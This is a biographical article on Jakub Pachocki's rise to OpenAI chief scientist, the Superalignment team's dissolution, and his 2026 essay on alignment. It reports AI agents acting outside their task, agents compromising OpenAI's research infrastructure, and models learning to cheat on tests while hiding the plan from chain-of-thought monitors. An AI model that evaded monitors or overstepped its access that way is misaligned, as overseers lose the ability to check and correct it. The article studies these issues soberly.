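On 16 November 2023, the board voted to dismiss Altman, and it told him at about noon the next day. Sutskever was one of the four directors who made the decision. They also removed Brockman as chair of the board, and he resigned as president that evening.

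Pachocki resigned later the same night. According to Scott, Altman had just put him in charge of OpenAI's main models. Scott also said that Pachocki and many other researchers contacted Altman and Brockman to find out what had happened, expressed their loyalty and said they would resign. Pachocki was one of a handful who did so that Friday. The Times reported that Sidor left as well, as did Aleksander Mądry, with whom Pachocki had discussed the move to machine learning at Harvard.

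Altman had recently promoted Pachocki, so gratitude may have played some part. But support for Altman went well beyond the people he had promoted. By the Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Unlike most of them, Pachocki had already resigned, and he did so before Nadella proposed on the Saturday that Altman move to Microsoft.

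Sutskever signed the letter too, and wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. He later testified that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed. By late on 21 November, the two sides had agreed that Altman would return as chief executive and that Sutskever, Toner and Tasha McCauley would leave the board. Pachocki also came back and remained director of research.

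Sutskever was still chief scientist, but it was unclear what he would do. Metz (2024), in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, quotes a blog post published after Altman's return, which said the company was still "discussing how he can continue his work at OpenAI". No public answer came for almost six months. Moon (2024), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist departs months after failed Altman ouster*, cites reports that nobody had seen Sutskever in the office since the crisis and that Pachocki had taken over his responsibilities.

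This claim is second-hand, because Moon was summarising other outlets, mainly the Times. But it is plausible. If Scott was right, Pachocki already ran the main model research, and someone had to do the rest of the job. If the claim is true, Pachocki did much of a chief scientist's work for about half a year before he got the title.

### The announcement of 14 May 2024

Altman told the staff on 14 May that Sutskever was leaving and that Pachocki would replace him. In the message, which OpenAI also published, he called the departure "very sad to me". He described Sutskever as "easily one of the greatest minds of our generation", a guiding light of the field and a dear friend, and wrote that OpenAI would not be what it was without him. He did not mention the board's vote or the months that followed.

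He then described Pachocki as "also easily one of the greatest minds of our generation". Using the same phrase for both men was a tactful way to hand over the post, but it doesn't help much in comparing them. Altman's other reason for choosing Pachocki was that he had "run many of our most important projects", which the credits for OpenAI Five and GPT-4 support. Altman was also "very confident" that Pachocki would lead OpenAI to "rapid and safe progress" towards AGI that benefits everyone. He did not explain how Pachocki should balance speed against safety if they conflicted.

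Sutskever endorsed his successor on X, writing that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman, Brockman and Murati, and now "under the excellent research leadership of @merettm" (MediaPost, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Stepping Down*). @merettm is Pachocki's account, named after "meret", the name he had used in programming contests.

People had been asking since November what Sutskever had seen at OpenAI to make him turn on Altman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, had recently said that he resigned after losing confidence in the company. Fortune (2024) took Sutskever's statement to suggest that he was leaving for a different reason, to work on a project he called personally meaningful. A farewell post is weak evidence of why someone left, since people seldom criticise a company in one. Still, Sutskever chose to praise Pachocki's leadership when he could have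 just thanked his colleagues.

Pachocki replied that Sutskever had introduced him to deep learning research and had been "a mentor to me, and a great collaborator for many years". In a post quoted by Science in Poland, he called Sutskever's vision of what deep learning could become "foundational" to OpenAI and to the field. This agrees with what he has said elsewhere about his early days at the company. His account is far more generous than Scott's remark about years of little or no progress, which concerned one research problem rather than a whole career.

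In June 2024 Sutskever announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence. When a lawyer asked him in the 2025 deposition why he had left OpenAI, he said he had "a big new vision" and that a new company seemed a better place for it. He described Safe Superintelligence's purpose as "a new and different kind of research". He didn't mention Pachocki or the promotion in that answer. His explanation is compatible with the reports that he had lost his responsibilities, since a researcher with a new idea has less reason to stay at a company where someone else directs the research.

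## What the post covered under Sutskever and under Pachocki

Pachocki inherited Sutskever's title, but the job had changed. In summer 2023 Sutskever was a founder, a board member and the senior researcher, and he co-led the main team on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. By spring 2024 he had lost his board seat and, reportedly, most of his duties. Pachocki took over directing research but didn't get a board seat or the alignment team.

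| Part of the job | Sutskever | Pachocki |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | Yes, December 2015 | No, joined in 2017 |
| Board seat | Until November 2023 | None on appointment in May 2024, and no sign of one since |
| Research direction | Research director from December 2015, later chief scientist; role unclear after November 2023 | Sets the road map, as he described the job in August 2025 |
| Managing researchers | Senior to Pachocki until October 2023 | Shared with Bob McGrew until September 2024, then with Mark Chen |
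| Alignment | Joint leader of the Superalignment team from July 2023; role unclear after November 2023 | Did not take over the team; John Schulman led alignment from May to August 2024 |
| Safety decisions | Director's vote until November 2023 | Safety and Security Committee from 28 May 2024, probably until that September |

### Sutskever's title and his vote

OpenAI's founding announcement in December 2015 named Sutskever as research director, which was then the top research job. He later became chief scientist. Metz also calls Pachocki "Research Director", but the post Pachocki held in 2023 was not the top research job.

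As chief scientist, Sutskever could argue with Altman, but he could vote to dismiss him only because he also sat on the board. He lost his seat within days of casting that vote, so Pachocki inherited the post without a board seat.

Sutskever's authority as a founder is harder to measure. A former employee told Fortune (2024) that without him OpenAI was "a different company", but this person had left before the board crisis and would have remembered Sutskever at the height of his influence. By September 2024, only two of the 11 co-founders, Altman and Zaremba, still worked there full-time, so Pachocki stood out less for not being a founder than he would have a few years earlier.

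### Who manages the researchers

On OpenAI's podcast in August 2025, Pachocki said his main responsibility was "setting the research road map for the company". He said this meant deciding which technical path to bet on and which long-term research to pursue. He didn't mention managing people, and another executive has done much of that throughout Pachocki's time in the post.

At first this was Bob McGrew. Li (2024) gives McGrew's title in September 2024 as chief research officer, based on his LinkedIn profile, but he may have had a different one when Pachocki was appointed in May. McGrew announced his departure on 25 September 2024, the same day as Murati. Altman then promoted Mark Chen from vice president to senior vice president of research, to lead the research organisation "in partnership with" Pachocki.

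Chen later took McGrew's old title, chief research officer. NeuronFeed's *Mark Chen* dates this to March 2025, but the date is uncertain because the same page still lists him as senior vice president. He was still chief research officer in June 2026, when he appeared in Latent Space's *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026).

Pachocki's job overlaps with Chen's. Chen has agreed with an interviewer's description that the two shape the direction of research together and that Chen also decides which projects get computing power. He added that researchers try to strike backroom deals for graphics processors. Chen's control of computing power limits what a road map can do, since a project that Pachocki favours still needs processors. It is unclear who decides if they disagree.

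### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023, under Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI more capable than people. It publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had at the time. Leike resigned almost as soon as Sutskever's departure became public, and it was unclear at first whether Pachocki would inherit the team.

On 17 May, Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and was integrating its work more deeply into the research teams. The company said the integration had begun "weeks ago". If so, the break-up started before Pachocki became chief scientist, although he may have had a say in it as director of research.

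OpenAI gave the scientific leadership of alignment to John Schulman, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*. Schulman was a natural choice because he was a co-founder and had led reinforcement learning and alignment for GPT-4. He left for Anthropic, a rival AI company, less than three months later, in August.

Leike wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint was partly about resources. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. PYMNTS, summarising another outlet's report, says Leike had struggled to get resources and that Sutskever's exit was the final straw.

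### A seat on the safety committee

On 28 May 2024 the board formed a Safety and Security Committee, and Pachocki became a member as chief scientist. OpenAI (2024) wrote that he and four other technical and policy experts "will also be on the committee", and that it would consult two former officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI forms safety and security committee to oversee AI projects* (2024) counts nine members, including Pachocki.

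The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. Four directors, including Altman, led the committee, and the other five members were OpenAI executives, so six of the nine were in effect reviewing their own organisation.

Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that in September 2024 OpenAI removed Altman from the committee, put it under independent directors and gave it more power. Pachocki presumably left at the same time, because he was an employee and not a director. If so, his formal role in the board's safety work lasted less than four months. He could still influence safety through his choice of research, but he would no longer have sat on the committee that checked it.

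### Reasoning models and the automated researcher

The reasoning models came out of work Pachocki began before his promotion. In his essay "An Alien Mind", which OpenAI published on 6 September 2026, he dates the first convincing results to mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow. He and Sidor spent the night of those results at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetimes. The mid-2023 date makes it more likely that reasoning was the unnamed research Kevin Scott praised in November 2023.

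As chief scientist, Pachocki has made an automated AI researcher the main goal. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reported that OpenAI had adopted it as its "North Star" and that Pachocki imagined "a whole research lab in a data center". The plan has two stages:

- **A research intern by September 2026.** This is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI has met this goal.
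- **An automated AI researcher by March 2028.** People would still supervise it, but it would advance deep learning and alignment research itself.

The aim leads towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which can then do better research. Pachocki writes in his essay that OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics research by concentrating on it, but it has put self-improvement and automated alignment research first because they seem more urgent.

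He writes that OpenAI focuses on self-improvement because it is "the only way to remain at the frontier", and gives a similar reason for its decision to seek far more computing power after 2017. He thinks a laboratory that falls behind has little influence over how AGI turns out. He adds that this does not make a great acceleration the right choice for the research community as a whole.

### The argument of "An Alien Mind"

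The essay starts with training, which repeats a simple adjustment an enormous number of times and produces a model too complex for anyone to describe fully. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model has human principles or will apply what it has learned as a person would.

Pachocki distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment is whether a model tries to do what it is asked to do. Value alignment is whether it acts reasonably when instructions conflict or the situation is new, even if it believes nobody is watching. He thinks value alignment matters more in the long run, and he sees a weakness in each of the two main ways of training for it.

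One way is to reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, usually with another AI as the judge. This works well on average, but it depends on how well training covers the situations the model will meet later. Pachocki gives the example of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of their training.

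The other way is to build on good patterns in pretraining data. But if developers then train the model hard on difficult objectives, it can learn to distort thoughts that seem aligned so that they justify whatever achieves the goal.

Since neither method is reliable, Pachocki says that checking a model's alignment is arguably even more important than the training techniques. To check alignment, OpenAI has relied mainly on monitoring the model's written chain of thought. Suppose a model has to make a program pass a set of tests. Training rewards the result but does not grade the reasoning, so a model that plans to cheat has no direct incentive to keep the plan out of its chain of thought, where a monitor can read it. If training also punished suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to cheat without writing about it.

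Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to protect it from this kind of pressure, and secondarily to stop others from training their own models on it. But he reports that monitoring has become less dependable. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing their reasoning down.

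He concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He wants binding safety standards, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Until those exist, he expects and hopes that laboratories will slow down voluntarily.

Pachocki also writes in the essay that the best argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is defence. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and defenders need capable AI to secure those systems and stop rogue agents. He accepts this argument but says it must not become "an excuse for recklessness". But a laboratory can use it to justify almost any new model, because a stronger one would usually help defenders too. His answer to this problem depends on the shared standards he is asking for.

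### What OpenAI reported the same day

On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI also published figures on how quickly AI was speeding up its research. Constantin (2026) presented the two together in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the research organisation's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the total time people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices.

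Running time does not measure output, and people still directed much of the work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents also did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind the usage figures because computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate would limit it.

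In the same report, OpenAI admitted that it did not yet know how to get safely to full, aligned self-improvement. It also described slowing its own work. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

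A later restriction had less effect on the total amount of training. On 7 August, OpenAI confined the Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, in the workloads OpenAI analysed, the processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. It follows that the other models had already been using about three times as much computing power as Astra-class models, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

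This matters for Pachocki's proposal because a rule that restricts one model may slow work on that model while researchers use the processors for something else. That could be the intended result, if the other work is safer. But a general slowdown would also require deciding what happens to the spare computing power, as OpenAI acknowledged.

Both documents can be sincere. Pachocki thinks that OpenAI has to stay at the frontier as long as others are racing and that all the laboratories should slow down together. But every laboratory can reason the same way, and then none of them slows down. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the essay an excellent warning in *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (2026). He also noted that progress could be steered and had so far mostly gone towards self-improvement.

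Pachocki was still chief scientist in December 2026, when he told MIT Technology Review that an AI arms race was his biggest concern. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026) summarises the interview. He said the industry needed a stopping point for how capable models may become, but that a company that slowed down alone risked handing control to those that did not. This is hard to reconcile with the promise in the essay that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.

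A stopping point needs a common measure, and Pachocki has proposed perplexity. It is a standard way of expressing how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^L,

where L is the loss, the same measure that OpenAI predicted for GPT-4. A loss of about 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Pachocki argues that ordinary benchmarks are easier to game and leave more room for interpretation.

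Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief scientific officer, was more hesitant. He objected that perplexity is a poor measure of a model's full range of abilities, that laboratories can game it too, and that they might respond by putting more effort into post-training, the stages after pretraining. The last objection is serious for a company whose reasoning models rely so heavily on reinforcement learning, because a cap on perplexity alone would not limit post-training.

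### Did safety lose a senior advocate?

In May 2024, many people outside OpenAI thought it had stopped taking safety seriously. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) pointed out that the company had just lost Sutskever and Jan Leike, the two leaders of the team it had created to guard against catastrophe. Leike may have been the greater loss in day-to-day work. His colleague Carroll Wainwright wrote, in a post quoted by Fortune, that "no one pushed harder" than Leike to make AGI safe.

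Later departures strengthened the case. By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who had left, including Schulman. In September, OpenAI created a mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam to promote its stated mission, but it later disbanded the team and moved the team's seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In July 2026, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving as the company put safety and research under one new vice president, according to Stan's (2026) *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.

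Sutskever's departure may not have been the turning point. The Superalignment team did not get its promised computing power even while he was chief scientist, so having an advocate in that post was not enough. He had also lost his board vote six months earlier, in November 2023. If safety lost a powerful advocate when he lost influence, most of that loss came then. The board committee's new independence in September 2024 may have replaced part of what his seat had provided.

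Pachocki has also used the post to argue for caution. He defended the rule against grading a model's reasoning and has called for outside limits that would bind OpenAI. OpenAI says it has moved safety work deeper into model development. The case for combining safety with research is reasonable, because people who join a project early can change how a model is trained.

But the drawback of the combination is that Pachocki has to weigh controlling very capable AI against a road map aimed at building it by 2028. Sutskever and Leike led a team whose whole purpose was controlling such AI, and Sutskever, as a director, could take a disagreement to the board. Pachocki may well be as worried as Sutskever was, but he has less formal power to act on it.
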